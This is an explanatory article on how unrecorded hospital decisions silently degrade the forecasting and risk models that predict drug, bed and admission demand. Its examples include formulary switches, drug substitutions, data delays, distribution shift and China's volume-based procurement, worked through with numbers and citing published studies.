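# How unrecorded operational changes silently break hospital forecasting models

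## What hospital forecasts predict and what their data leave out

A hospital forecasting model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how much of a resource a hospital will need, such as vials of a drug, beds on a ward, or nurses in an emergency department. Planners use the estimates to place orders and write rotas days or weeks ahead. Nearly all of these models find patterns in the hospital's past records and project them forward, which works as long as the conditions behind the records stay roughly the same.

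Hospitals often change the conditions their forecasts depend on. A committee replaces one antibiotic with another on the formulary (the hospital's list of approved drugs), or a ward closes six beds because it cannot staff them. Often nobody records the decision in any data that the model reads. The forecast then still reflects the old conditions, and no alarm goes off because no software has failed. Researchers have studied the resulting errors mostly in models of bed demand and patient risk. Direct evidence from pharmacy models in daily use is scarce, so conclusions about drug forecasting often rely on analogy with those other models.

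### The forecasting tasks

The most basic target is the number of people who will arrive at the emergency department. Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, forecast hourly arrivals at a hospital in Madinah, Saudi Arabia. They built 183 inputs, all derived from the time of day, the calendar and earlier arrivals. Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, compared five methods of predicting daily totals a week ahead, using eight years of visits to one American department.

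A bed manager needs to know how many emergency patients will be admitted. In England, a national tool forecasts daily emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead for each hospital trust and for broad age groups. By the end of 2025 it had 170 active users a month across 50 NHS organisations, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*. To forecast a few hours ahead, a model can use data on the patients already in the building. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) predicts each emergency patient's probability of admission and the time until a doctor decides, then combines these predictions into a running request for beds. For example, three patients with admission probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 are expected to need 1.6 beds in total. In a simulation built on one partner hospital's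 data, these early requests cut the time that admitted patients waited for a bed by 30 to 70 per cent, but left some prepared beds idle.

Drug forecasting is often much cruder. Most Chinese hospitals plan purchases from the previous month's consumption or preset reorder thresholds, according to *Comparative performance of multiple predictive models constructed for budesonide nebulized formulation requirements*. *Pharmacy inventory management practices and constraints in Asia-Pacific hospitals*, a systematic review, found accounts of medicine forecasting for public hospitals in only four countries. The usual method there was an annual estimate from past consumption, commonly with 10 or 15 per cent added. Such a rule is still a very simple forecasting model, and it depends as heavily as a neural network does on the future resembling the past.

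### From dispensing record to purchase order

Software that reorders a hospital's medicines starts with a record of each quantity that leaves the store. *Learning to replenish* (2026), a study of automated ordering for two pharmacies inside one hospital, uses typical hospital data, with 52 weeks of entries covering 2,447 medicines. Each entry gives the date, time, pharmacy location, medicine name and quantity, but not the reason the medicine was taken. If a ward draws twelve vials of an injectable antibiotic because its usual drug is out of stock, the entry looks the same as any other for twelve vials.

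The quantity a hospital counts also matters. *A Service-Constrained Two-Stage Stochastic Programming Framework for Hospital Pharmacy Medication Supply* (Rojas and Muñoz-Aguirre, 2026) uses requested demand, the amount units asked the logistics department for, for 13 medicines over 48 months at a Chilean public hospital. Dispensing records would have been riskier, because when a medicine is out of stock they show a zero that looks like a lack of need (demand censoring). But requests can be distorted too. Pharmacists consulted for the study pointed out that budgets, existing stock and supplier availability all alter what a unit asks for, even when its patients' needs stay the same.

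A model then converts the history into an expected rate of use. It may be a plain average, or a probability distribution with a trend added. The ordering system needs that rate to set a reorder level, the stock quantity at which it places a new order. A common rule appears in *A Hybrid Discrete-Event and Agent-Based Simulation Approach to Model Circular Supply Chains* (2026), which simulates hospital stocks of surgical scissors:

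> reorder level = average daily demand × average lead time + safety stock

Lead time is the number of days between order and delivery. Safety stock is a reserve that grows with the variability of daily demand and delivery times. If the pharmacy uses 10 vials of the antibiotic a day, delivery takes 5 days and the reserve is 20 vials, the system raises a purchase order when stock falls to the reorder level of 70. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding principles of medicines inventory management*, NHS pharmacy systems usually take account of the supplier's lead time, predicted usage, stock already on order and a target holding in weeks when setting the size of an order. The guidance describes ordering at a minimum level as the most common arrangement in NHS hospitals. The alternative is to top stock up to a maximum at set intervals.

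Pharmacists can override the calculation by fixing the minimum by hand, and the NHS guidance recommends this in some cases, such as a rarely used antibiotic of which the hospital must always hold a full course. But a fixed minimum becomes wrong when demand changes. If use of the antibiotic doubles to 20 vials a day while the minimum stays at 70, those 70 vials last only three and a half days. Delivery still takes five days, so the hospital has none for a day and a half. This happens in every ordering cycle until somebody changes the setting. If each order is for 140 vials, deliveries also come every seven days instead of every fourteen. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing high frequency order lines* warns that minimum levels that do not follow rising demand lead to repeated deliveries of the same medicine and frequent stockouts.

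An automatic reorder level avoids this only if its usage prediction keeps up with demand. If the model still predicts 10 vials a day when wards need 20, it will recalculate the level every night and get 70 vials each time. The shelf empties just as it would under a fixed minimum, and the cause is harder to find because the level appears to be current.

### Three ways for a change to go unrecorded

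An unrecorded operational change is a decision or condition that alters demand or care but is missing from the model's data or enters it too late. Rojas and Muñoz-Aguirre asked three hospital pharmacists why requests for a medicine might rise, fall or stop. The pharmacists said requests might rise because of new indications, new clinical programmes, stricter adherence to protocols, substitution for another drug, or the centralising of treatments that patients used to get elsewhere. Requests might fall after a safety warning, a replacement therapy or a lower dosing frequency. Months with no requests at all could result from advance purchasing or the timing of paperwork. None of these causes appears in a monthly series of quantities. Because the medicines in the study were anonymous, the pharmacists were describing possible causes in general, and their answers don't show how often each one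 occurs.

Some changes are never written down. Nurses on a short-staffed ward may settle on a different routine without being told to. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who build patient-level prediction models, notes that staff may know somewhat more than the record system contains, partly from conversations with patients and partly from what the guide calls organisational knowledge.

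Probably more often, the change is written down somewhere outside the model's data, such as the minutes of the committee that keeps the formulary, a rota, or an email from the chief pharmacist. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023) lists data sources for hospital machine learning, including demographics, costs, laboratory results, medications, imaging reports and clinical notes. Nearly everything on the list concerns an individual patient, so decisions about how the hospital runs have no natural place there.

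NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) lists the datasets behind the admissions tool that hospitals in England use. They cover emergency attendances, admitted-patient records, aggregated situation reports on emergency care, weather, and reference tables that map hospital sites to trusts and regions. The tool also uses bank holidays. Staffing levels and ward closures are not listed. The tool does account for one kind of organisational change, using a dataset of trust mergers to adjust its totals. Without that dataset, a merger would look like a collapse of admissions at one trust and a surge at another. An operational decision can therefore become an input if someone maintains a table of it. The list alone does not prove that leaving out staffing and closures makes the tool less accurate, though admissions do depend partly on whether a bed is available.

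Other changes reach the data too late. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals filed earlier cases under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In a model that used these codes in March, the new disease would have appeared as a rise in old ones. Ordinary delays are far more common. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined a model that predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Data took between a day and a week to travel from the patient record to the research warehouse the team had used to develop the model. For live use, the team had to build a second route, with a delay of up to eight hours. In England, two of the admissions tool's main historical sources are not updated daily either, and NHS England supplements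 them with a live feed.

Late data also cause problems in training, because the historical records already contain them. Diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, a widely used public database of hospital records, have no timestamp, and staff typically assign them at discharge. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded these codes from a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours of intensive care, since no one could verify that they existed by then. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues, which found that 37 of 92 studies using this family of databases to predict outcomes of the same hospital stay relied on codes finalised only after the patient had left. Such a model scores well on old records but loses some of its best inputs when used on current patients.

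### What a hidden condition does to a model

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard types. X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome given those inputs, which a forecasting model is trained to estimate.

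Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a hospital might admit more elderly patients than before, although patients of any given age still need the same drugs. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. Butler and colleagues give the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes. They use the term only when P(X) stays constant, whereas Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, use it for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. The broader definition suits hospitals better because a change of practice rarely leaves the mix of patients exactly as it was. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a disease might become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

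These names classify shifts by how they change the data, and quite different causes can change the data in the same way. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators find that its inputs have a different distribution there. They apply the textbook correction for covariate shift, which reweights the training cases to resemble the new ones, but performance hardly improves. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right correction was to recalibrate the measurements. The investigators could not have discovered this by comparing the two distributions.

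Unrecorded operational changes mostly act as a hidden common cause, a condition U that influences both the model's inputs X and the outcome Y. A nurse shortage is a plausible example, since it may lengthen stays, which changes the patient-days used as input, and may also change which drugs the ward uses. Butler and colleagues call a change in such a condition a confounder shift. A change in how often shortages occur will alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X), even if the way shortages affect stays, and the way stays and shortages together affect drug use, remain the same. Reddy and colleagues, who analyse the same situation mathematically, add that the joint distribution of X and Y for any given value of U remains stable. But this stability cannot be found in the data because nobody has recorded U.

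Omitting a variable can reverse the relationship a model learns, which is worse than making its predictions less precise. Reddy and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which Y depended on X and on a hidden variable U, whose average differed between environments. Y rose with X within every environment, but a linear regression trained on the pooled data without U gave X a negative coefficient. Adding an input that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments. In a pharmacy, purchases of the replacement drug might provide similar information about the formulary decision.

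One line of probability captures the mechanism:

> P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) · P(u | X)

Here Y is the outcome, such as the number of vials a hospital uses, and X is the model's inputs, such as patient-days, ward and month. u is one possible state of the unrecorded condition, such as "the old protocol is in force". P(Y | X, u) is the chance of each level of use given both the inputs and that state, and P(u | X) is the chance of that state given the inputs alone. Σᵤ adds up the product of these two probabilities over all possible states. This formula is the law of total probability, and *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) uses it to show why classifiers fail when a hidden condition's connection with the inputs changes.

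A model trained without the unrecorded condition u learns only P(Y | X), an average of P(Y | X, u) over the values of u. The weights in that average, P(u | X), reflect how often each condition held during the training period. When a committee changes the protocol, patients under either protocol have the same needs as before, so P(Y | X, u) stays the same, but the weights change overnight and the learned average is out of date. A protocol that was never used during the training period is a harder case, because its weight was zero and the records contain nothing about the demand it creates.

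Suppose that 1,000 patient-days require 100 vials under the old protocol and 40 under the new one, and that the model's inputs (patient-days, ward, season and the patients' ages) are identical in both periods. The model will then give the same forecast for both. A forecast of 100 is correct under the old protocol but 60 vials too high under the new one. A forecast of 40 is correct under the new protocol but 60 too low under the old one, and a forecast of 70 is off by 30 under both. For any single forecast, the two errors add up to at least 60 vials. Only information about u can lower that minimum, so a better algorithm or a longer history with the same columns would not help.

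The forecast depends on the mix of protocols in the training data. If the old protocol covered 90% of the patient-days in the history, a model that predicts the average learns to forecast 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 vials. After a complete switch to the new protocol, it over-forecasts by 54 vials. An input monitor won't detect the problem because it tests only for changes in the data going into the model, and those data have not changed.

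Real changes are seldom as simple as a switch between two protocols. Butler and colleagues concede that shifts in workflow, resource allocation or professional norms may be hard to describe mathematically in this way, though they may matter just as much. A nursing shortage varies in severity and from shift to shift, and staff adapt to it over time. The formula still shows what is missing, but somebody has to decide what to record as u.

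### How hospitals measure accuracy

Whether anyone notices a 60-vial error depends on how the hospital checks its forecasts. Before deployment, developers usually check a model by holdout validation, which means training it on one part of the historical data and testing it on another part withheld from training. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding faults in how data are divided, explains that a random division of time-ordered records can let a model train on information from after the moment it is supposed to predict. Rojas and Muñoz-Aguirre avoided this by testing in calendar order. They trained on months 1 to 36 and predicted month 37, then added month 37 to the training data and predicted month 38, and so on up to month 48, which gave 156 tests across the 13 medicines. Even this method can only test a model under conditions that held in the past.

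The most common measure of accuracy for forecasts of quantities such as vials or admissions is the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the forecast and the actual figure, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. In the Chilean data, accounting for trends and for dependence between months reduced this error from about 3,500 units to 2,782. Because the error is measured in units, high-volume medicines dominate the average, and a bad forecast for a rarely used antidote barely changes it.

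Mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the actual figure before averaging, which puts large and small items on one scale. It can score a shortage as a much smaller error than a surplus of the same size. A forecast of 100 vials when wards need 40 counts as an error of 150 per cent, while a forecast of 40 when they need 100 counts as 60 per cent, although both miss by 60 vials. The measure is also undefined when the actual figure is zero, as it was at least once for eight of the 13 Chilean medicines.

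An accurate forecast does not necessarily lead to the best order, either. Rojas and Muñoz-Aguirre compared several demand models in 900 simulated cases. In roughly three-quarters of them, the choice of model made almost no difference to cost. When ordering from one model was clearly cheapest, that model also fitted the past data best in only 13.7 per cent of cases.

Models that predict each patient's probability of admission or infection need other measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the patients it gives a 30 per cent chance of admission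 are admitted.

A model can rank patients correctly by their chance of admission and still greatly underestimate how many beds a hospital needs. For example, if 40 emergency patients have true admission probabilities that average 0.3, the hospital should prepare 12 beds. A model that gives each patient half the correct probability predicts only 6 beds, but its AUROC is unchanged because the patients are still in the right order.

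The Michigan infection model had a milder problem. Ötles and colleagues compared its results on stored records from 2019–20 with its live predictions for 26,864 hospital stays in 2020–21. AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of uncertainty. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better), worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and the uncertainty ranges were far from overlapping. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, and ranking had hardly changed, so the damage was probably to calibration. The team traced most of the gap to the new data route rather than to changes in patients or care, even though the model went live in the first year of the pandemic.

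## Formulary switches and drug substitutions

A hospital switches a drug when it stops using one product as its standard choice and gives another to the same patients. The replacement may be the same substance from another manufacturer, a different substance for the same condition, or a biosimilar, which is a close copy of a biological medicine that another company developed first. Patients need about as much treatment as before, but the recorded use of each product changes abruptly, so a forecast built on either record goes wrong as soon as prescribing moves. Health services have published the volumes used before and after many switches, but hardly any of these publications tested a forecast, so the forecasting error mostly has to be calculated from those volumes.

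### From committee decision to dispensing record

*Uptake of biosimilar trastuzumab in Denmark compared with other European countries* (Azuz, Newton and colleagues, 2021) describes how Danish hospitals began replacing the original version of the cancer drug trastuzumab with a biosimilar in summer 2018. An expert committee first assesses whether a biosimilar works as well and as safely as the original. Analysts then compare the full costs, including nurses' time. Amgros, the national purchasing body, runs a tender that usually has one winner. Once Amgros has secured a cheaper product, a task force tells hospital pharmacies so that they can plan how to use up the old stock. The task force also prepares doctors and patients for the change.

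The committee's decision does not appear in the dispensing data, which can stay unchanged for months. Often the first visible effect is a fall in purchase orders, weeks before dispensing falls, because the pharmacy stops buying the old drug while wards use up the remaining stock. At the contract date, orders can exceed use, because the first order for the new product has to fill empty shelves as well as meet that week's need. A model that treats this order as ordinary consumption will forecast too much demand.

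Prescribing itself changes when a hospital adds a prompt to its electronic record or edits the order sets, the preselected lists from which doctors prescribe. Yokohama City University Hospital added a prompt in October 2018, when it adopted a formulary for carbapenems, a group of powerful injectable antibiotics. *Impact of hospital formulary intervention on carbapenem use* (Okamura, Katagiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a list of recommended drugs then popped up whenever a doctor entered a prescription.

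Some prescribers and patients stay with the old product, so its use doesn't fall to zero. In July 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs changed its preferred combination inhaler for asthma and chronic lung disease from a propellant-driven inhaler to a dry-powder one. Rabin, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a Metered-Dose Inhaler to Dry-Powder Inhaler National Formulary Transition*, followed 347,486 patients who received combination inhalers both before and after the change. By the end of 2022, 74.9% had moved to the new product. Most facilities moved more than 80% of their patients, but a few moved far fewer under the same national formulary.

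The new item starts with little or no history. It usually has its own stock code, and its pack or vial may hold a different amount of drug. The link between the two codes may be missing from the model's data and exist only in a document or an agreement between colleagues. *Availability and Use of Therapeutic Interchange Policies in Managing Antimicrobial Shortages* reports a survey on South African public hospitals' policies for therapeutic interchange, the practice of replacing a prescribed drug with an agreed alternative. Of the 39 responses, 13 referred to a memo from the national health department and four to an internal arrangement between pharmacists and prescribers.

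### What a switch does to a moving average

Suppose wards use 400 vials of drug A and 50 of drug B every week. The committee makes B the standard choice, and 90% of A's use, or 360 vials, moves to B, one vial for one. Weekly use of A falls to 40 vials and use of B rises to 410. The pharmacy forecasts each drug's use as the average of the previous eight weeks. Assume B never runs out, so recorded use equals need.

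| Week after the switch | Forecast for A | Actual use of A | Forecast for B | Actual use of B | Error on each drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 50 | 410 | 360 |
| 2 | 355 | 40 | 95 | 410 | 315 |
| 4 | 265 | 40 | 185 | 410 | 225 |
| 6 | 175 | 40 | 275 | 410 | 135 |
| 8 | 85 | 40 | 365 | 410 | 45 |
| 9 | 40 | 40 | 410 | 410 | 0 |

Each week one new figure replaces an old one in the average, so the error shrinks by 360 ÷ 8 = 45 vials. Over the eight weeks, the forecasts are 1,620 vials too low for B and 1,620 too high for A. Total use of the drug class, A and B together, stays at 450 vials a week after the switch, and so does the sum of the two forecasts. The error for the class is therefore zero throughout, and an accuracy score computed on class totals would hide the problem.

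The harm is greatest in the first days. B's reorder level allows for about 36 vials of use during the five-day delivery time, but wards now use that many in roughly 15 hours. After that, the pharmacy depends on whatever safety stock it held for a drug that few patients used to need.

Gradual uptake lowers the peak error but doesn't change the total. If the 360 vials switch over in weekly steps of 45, the largest weekly error is about 203 vials, but the errors last for 15 weeks and still add up to 1,620. A longer average increases the total error. For an n-week average, the total is 360 × (n + 1) ÷ 2, or 9,540 vials when n is 52.

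An annual plan does not adapt until the next planning round. If it is based on last year's use, it provides 2,600 vials of B for a year in which wards need 21,320, and the customary extra 10 per cent adds only 260. Some public systems plan even less often. *Pharmacy inventory management practices and constraints in Asia-Pacific hospitals* lists a forecast made every two years in Mumbai and one made every three years in Thailand, where planners derive each year's figures from it.

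A different dose ratio changes the forecast errors for B and for the class, but not for A. If patients need two vials of B for each vial of A, perhaps because B comes in half-strength vials, use of B rises to 770 vials a week. The forecast for B is then 720 vials short in week one and 3,240 short over eight weeks. The class total rises from 450 vials a week to 810, so the class forecast is 360 short in week one and 1,620 short over eight weeks. If half a vial of B replaces each vial of A, use of B rises only to 230 vials a week, and its forecast is 180 short in week one. The class total falls to 270, so the class forecast is 180 too high.

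Counting in a common unit removes most of this distortion. The World Health Organization assigns many drugs a defined daily dose, the assumed average daily maintenance dose for an adult taking the drug for its main purpose. Analysts divide the total quantity of a drug by this figure to get the number of daily doses. The Bennett Institute (2025) measures medicine use in English hospitals this way on its OpenPrescribing Hospitals platform. The class error returns to zero if the official doses of A and B have the same ratio as the doses doctors actually give. Trastuzumab has no official figure because its dose depends on body weight, so Azuz and colleagues had to estimate average doses from prescribing data. The official index also changes over time, so an analyst who applies a new edition only to recent months can create a jump in the series even though drug use has not changed.

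### Documented switches

The speed at which patients move to a substitute drug can vary widely. When biosimilars of adalimumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, reached Denmark, more than 90% of patients were using one within three weeks, according to *The Expiry of Humira® Market Exclusivity and the Entry of Adalimumab Biosimilars*. Biosimilar trastuzumab took three months to reach a 90% share there, by which time it had reached 50% in the next-fastest country, the Netherlands. British Columbia gave patients on etanercept, another anti-inflammatory, six months to switch. *Rapid monitoring of health services use following a policy to switch patients* found that 65.1% had switched by then and 88.1% after a year. These figures cover whole countries or a province, and a single hospital's may differ greatly. Still, a forecaster who knows only that a switch is coming could reasonably expect anywhere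 from half to nearly all of the old use to have moved after three months.

The form of a drug can matter as much as its price. Biosimilar trastuzumab came only as an infusion into a vein, while the original also came as a quicker injection under the skin. Danish hospitals gave up the injection almost entirely within a year. In Hungary the injection kept about half the market, and Norway continued to use mainly the original until a second biosimilar arrived eight months after the first. Azuz and colleagues report that some Danish clinics had to open for longer, hire nurses or buy infusion chairs when they returned to infusions, so a drug switch can also upset forecasts of clinic capacity.

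Many switches are soon followed by another. Denmark moved to a different trastuzumab biosimilar at the beginning of 2020, about a year and a half after the first, so the first product never had two full years of stable history from which a model could learn a seasonal pattern. In Milan's health agency, 54.1% of 6,263 recorded switches over three years were from one biosimilar to another, according to *Ensuring Sustainability in Pharmaceutical Care*. *The impact of an 'evergreening' strategy nearing patent expiration* reports that the market share of the injected form of trastuzumab in the Netherlands rose from nothing in 2014 to 50% in 2017 and fell to 20% by 2020. Each hospital made its own decision to switch, according to the study, so national shares would have been a poor guide to any one pharmacy's demand.

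Some patients switch again after a substitution, either back to the old drug or to a third one. In the Veterans Affairs programme, 14.2% of those who moved to the new inhaler later received a different combination inhaler. Doctors there can request a drug that is off the formulary, and reviewers approved 91.4% of 23,350 such requests for inhalers. More than half the requests were for something other than the old standard product, and most of those were for a single third inhaler. In the worked example, this would mean that some of A's use had moved to a drug C that nobody had planned for.

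Hospitals also change demand by restricting or ranking drugs. Researchers usually study these measures with an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before the change and estimates any jump in level or change in slope after it. In Yokohama, the number of patients given doripenem, a second-choice carbapenem under the new formulary, fell from 198 to 79 between two 25-month periods. Its use was already declining, and the formulary was associated with a further drop. Meropenem, the first choice, rose from 85.9% to 90.2% of carbapenem patients, but the number receiving it fell from 1,577 to 1,451 because fewer patients received carbapenems overall. A pharmacist who knew only that meropenem had become the preferred drug might well have ordered more of it.

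When a Danish university hospital issued new antibiotic guidelines, its use of cefuroxime, ertapenem and piperacillin-tazobactam shifted at once, while use at four control hospitals changed only marginally, according to *A Multidisciplinary Intervention to Reduce Infections of ESBL- and AmpC-Producing, Gram-Negative Bacteria*. This comparison makes it clearer that the guidelines caused the shift. Some other policy changes have little measurable effect. Large urban hospitals in Alberta stopped requiring prior approval for restricted antibiotics in May 2022. In *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024) found an upward tendency in use that was not statistically significant. A hospital that had sharply raised its forecasts in response to the policy change would probably have overstocked.

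### China's volume-based procurement

The largest documented switches come from China's national volume-based procurement, which began in pilot cities in 2019. The state invites manufacturers to bid for a guaranteed volume of a drug, and public hospitals must then buy a set share of their previous year's volume from the winner. For most drugs, this replaces one manufacturer's version with another's.

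Zhao and Wu (2023), in *Impact of China's National Volume-Based Procurement on Drug Procurement Price*, analysed purchases of the policy's first 25 drugs by health institutions in Tianjin. Products that won the bidding rose from 10.6% of the volume in May to December 2018, before the policy, to 80.8% a year later and 86.1% the year after that. The change is similar to the one in the worked example, where B's share of its class goes from 11% to 91%. Six months into the policy, purchases of winning products were 1,037% above the level implied by earlier trends, while purchases of losing original brands were 76% below it and those of losing generics 83% below. Total purchases of the 25 drugs were only 3.75% lower. In the second round, the winning manufacturer changed for three of the 25 drugs, so their purchasers had to switch again.

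Other regions show the same pattern. *The change of drug utilization in China's public healthcare institutions* reports that winning products' share of volume rose from 17.0% to 73.6% in the pilot areas, while it stayed at about 20% in a control group. In *Understanding Heterogeneous Drug Procurement Behaviour of Healthcare Institutions Under Pooled Procurement*, Zhao, Cheng and Feng (2026) studied 7,012 institutions in four provinces and found that purchases of winning products rose by about 1,275% and those of losing products fell by 69.5%.

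The policy also commits hospitals to their forecasts. *Comparative performance of multiple predictive models constructed for budesonide nebulized formulation requirements* explains that hospitals declare their expected demand before each purchasing cycle, and the confirmed figure becomes the benchmark for what they must buy. Most hospitals estimate demand by scaling the previous year's purchases. When the declared figure is wrong, doctors may prescribe the drug inappropriately to meet the target or prescribe something else to avoid it, and the demand recorded later is then partly a result of the forecast.

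The budesonide study shows how badly a sophisticated model can do with a short history, and a newly adopted item has less than a year of relevant data right after a switch. The study's most accurate model combined a seasonal statistical method with machine learning and missed by 12.43% on average in 2025, after training on 36 months of data. In validation tests that began with only 24 months, the same model missed by 54.58% when forecasting six months ahead and by 123.82% when forecasting twelve. Repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier gave errors of 25.69% and 31.64% in those tests. The study does not test a forecast across a switch. Its data begin in January 2022, three months after the programme took in the drug, and they count milligrams, so a change of brand would not appear in them.

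### Drug codes as inputs to patient-risk models

A switch can also cause errors in models that predict patient outcomes, if they use drug codes as inputs. For example, a logistic regression for infection risk might add 1.2 to the log-odds of any patient who has received drug A. If a patient's other features imply a risk of 10%, the code for A raises the prediction to 27%. After the switch, an identical patient receives drug B. If B's code was absent from the training data, the model gives it no weight and predicts 10%. If doctors used to reserve B for patients in whom A had failed, the model may have learned to associate B with severe illness, in which case it will now overestimate the risk of ordinary patients.

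Even in normal times, a hospital drug code partly reflects what the pharmacy stocks. *Effect of therapeutic interchange on medication reconciliation during hospitalization and upon discharge* examined 555 medicines that older patients were taking when they entered one hospital in 2009–2010, all from drug classes in which substitutions are common. On admission, staff replaced 44% of these medicines with the formulary's equivalent.

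The best-known measurement of damage from changed codes concerns laboratory results and vital signs. In 2008 the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston moved to a new record system, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for instance, went from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. When a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) used the raw codes, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 for predicting death and by 0.10 for predicting a long stay. After clinical experts sorted the 181 codes into 68 groups, so that both heart-rate codes counted as one input, the losses shrank to 0.06 and 0.03.

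The team retrained the models on the raw codes every year, using all earlier data, but most did not recover quickly. The one neural network that began to recover needed about two years of new records. The random forest had an average AUROC of 0.82 when tested on randomly shuffled years, the usual practice with this database, but 0.76 when the team kept the years in order.

Later research found that such losses can be concentrated in certain patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) compared each year's model with the previous year's on the newer year's data. The gap in AUROC was much larger within certain subgroups than across all patients, so an outdated model might perform acceptably on average but poorly for some patients. Neither this study nor the Boston one measured a drug-code model before and after a formulary switch, so the size of that effect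 is still an inference.

Grouping codes also assumes that the grouped items affect patients in the same way, which may not be true of two inhalers in one class. In *Budesonide-Formoterol Metered-Dose Inhaler vs Fluticasone-Salmeterol Dry-Powder Inhaler*, Rabin, Seelye and colleagues (2025) compared veterans who switched inhalers with similar patients who did not. Within 180 days, 16.14% of the switched group and 15.64% of the others had been admitted to hospital. Admissions for respiratory causes and pneumonia were also more frequent after switching. The study was observational, but if the difference is real, a model that merges the two inhalers under one code will miss a small rise in risk. A hospital would also need slightly more beds, which a forecast of inhaler demand would not show.

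### Forecasting the class and splitting it by item

Demand forecasters can also group items by predicting the total for a drug class, which stays the same when a hospital switches between drugs in that class, and then dividing the total among the items. Totals are usually easier to predict, too. In *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization*, Angam, Beretta and colleagues (2023) found that forecasts of the manufacturer GSK's vaccine sales were more accurate for broad commercial segments than for product families. They left out the two most detailed levels of the product hierarchy so that each series had enough data, but a pharmacy cannot do that because it has to order particular items.

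The weak point is dividing the class forecast among individual items, which the standard method does using each item's past share of the total. In the worked example, B's past share is 50 out of 450, so even a perfect class forecast of 450 vials gives B only 50, which is 360 too few. *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series* (2020) gives the general reason: historical proportions do not account for change over time.

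A more elaborate approach, reconciliation, forecasts every level separately and then adjusts the results so that they add up. The best reconciliation methods reduced the errors in the GSK data. They would not correct the forecasts for A and B, which are wrong but already add up to the right total.

What the split needs is the fraction of A's use that will move to B. *Demand Transfer Estimation at Scale via Restricted Logit Modeling* (2026), a study of shop shelves, calls this fraction demand transference and adds it to the forecast of the remaining product:

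> new demand for B = old demand for B + ρ × old demand for A

Here ρ is the fraction of use that moves, 0.9 in the example. With the right value, the forecast for B is 410 vials from the first week. Even a rough value helps. If the pharmacist assumes 0.9 and only 0.75 of the use moves, B needs 350 vials and the forecast is 60 too high, but the moving average would have been 300 too low. Nobody can estimate ρ from the dispensing history before the switch, so somebody has to pass on the committee's decision with an estimate of how many prescribers will follow it.

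The remaining demand for A also needs a forecast, since some patients will still depend on it. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) points out that demand for single items is often intermittent, with a median of zero and a fractional mean, neither of which is a usable order quantity. For a drug that only a few patients still take, the pharmacy needs a range of plausible demand, or simply a fixed minimum stock.

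Forecasting by drug class fails when use shifts from one class to another. *Impact of an antimicrobial time-out program on antimicrobial consumption rate* reports that after Iran's national stewardship programme restricted certain antimicrobials, hospital use of imipenem, a carbapenem, fell by 65%, while use of piperacillin-tazobactam, a penicillin, rose by 88%. A carbapenem forecast would have been too high and a penicillin forecast too low. In Tianjin, purchases of substitute drugs outside the procurement scheme increased in seven of 12 therapeutic groups, mainly during the second round.

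A switch can also change the class total by changing how many people get treatment. Six months after prices fell in Tianjin, use of the antiviral drugs in the scheme was 40.7% above its expected level, possibly because more patients with hepatitis B could afford them.

Purchases at individual hospitals can also change sharply while regional totals stay stable. Across the four provinces that Zhao and colleagues studied, purchases of substitute drugs did not change significantly overall. But they fell by 65.2% among the institutions that had relied least on the drugs in the scheme, and rose by 1,011% among those that had relied on them most. If a hospital based its forecast for the drug class on the provincial trend, the forecast could have been too high by a factor of about three or too low by a factor of about eleven.

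## Shortages and rationing: when recorded use is not demand

After a drug switch, the dispensing record still shows how much of each product the wards needed, but during a shortage it does not. When stock runs out or a hospital rations what is left, recorded use falls below real need, a problem called demand censoring. A model trained on that record learns how much the hospital received, which may be well below what its patients needed.

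### How a low forecast confirms itself

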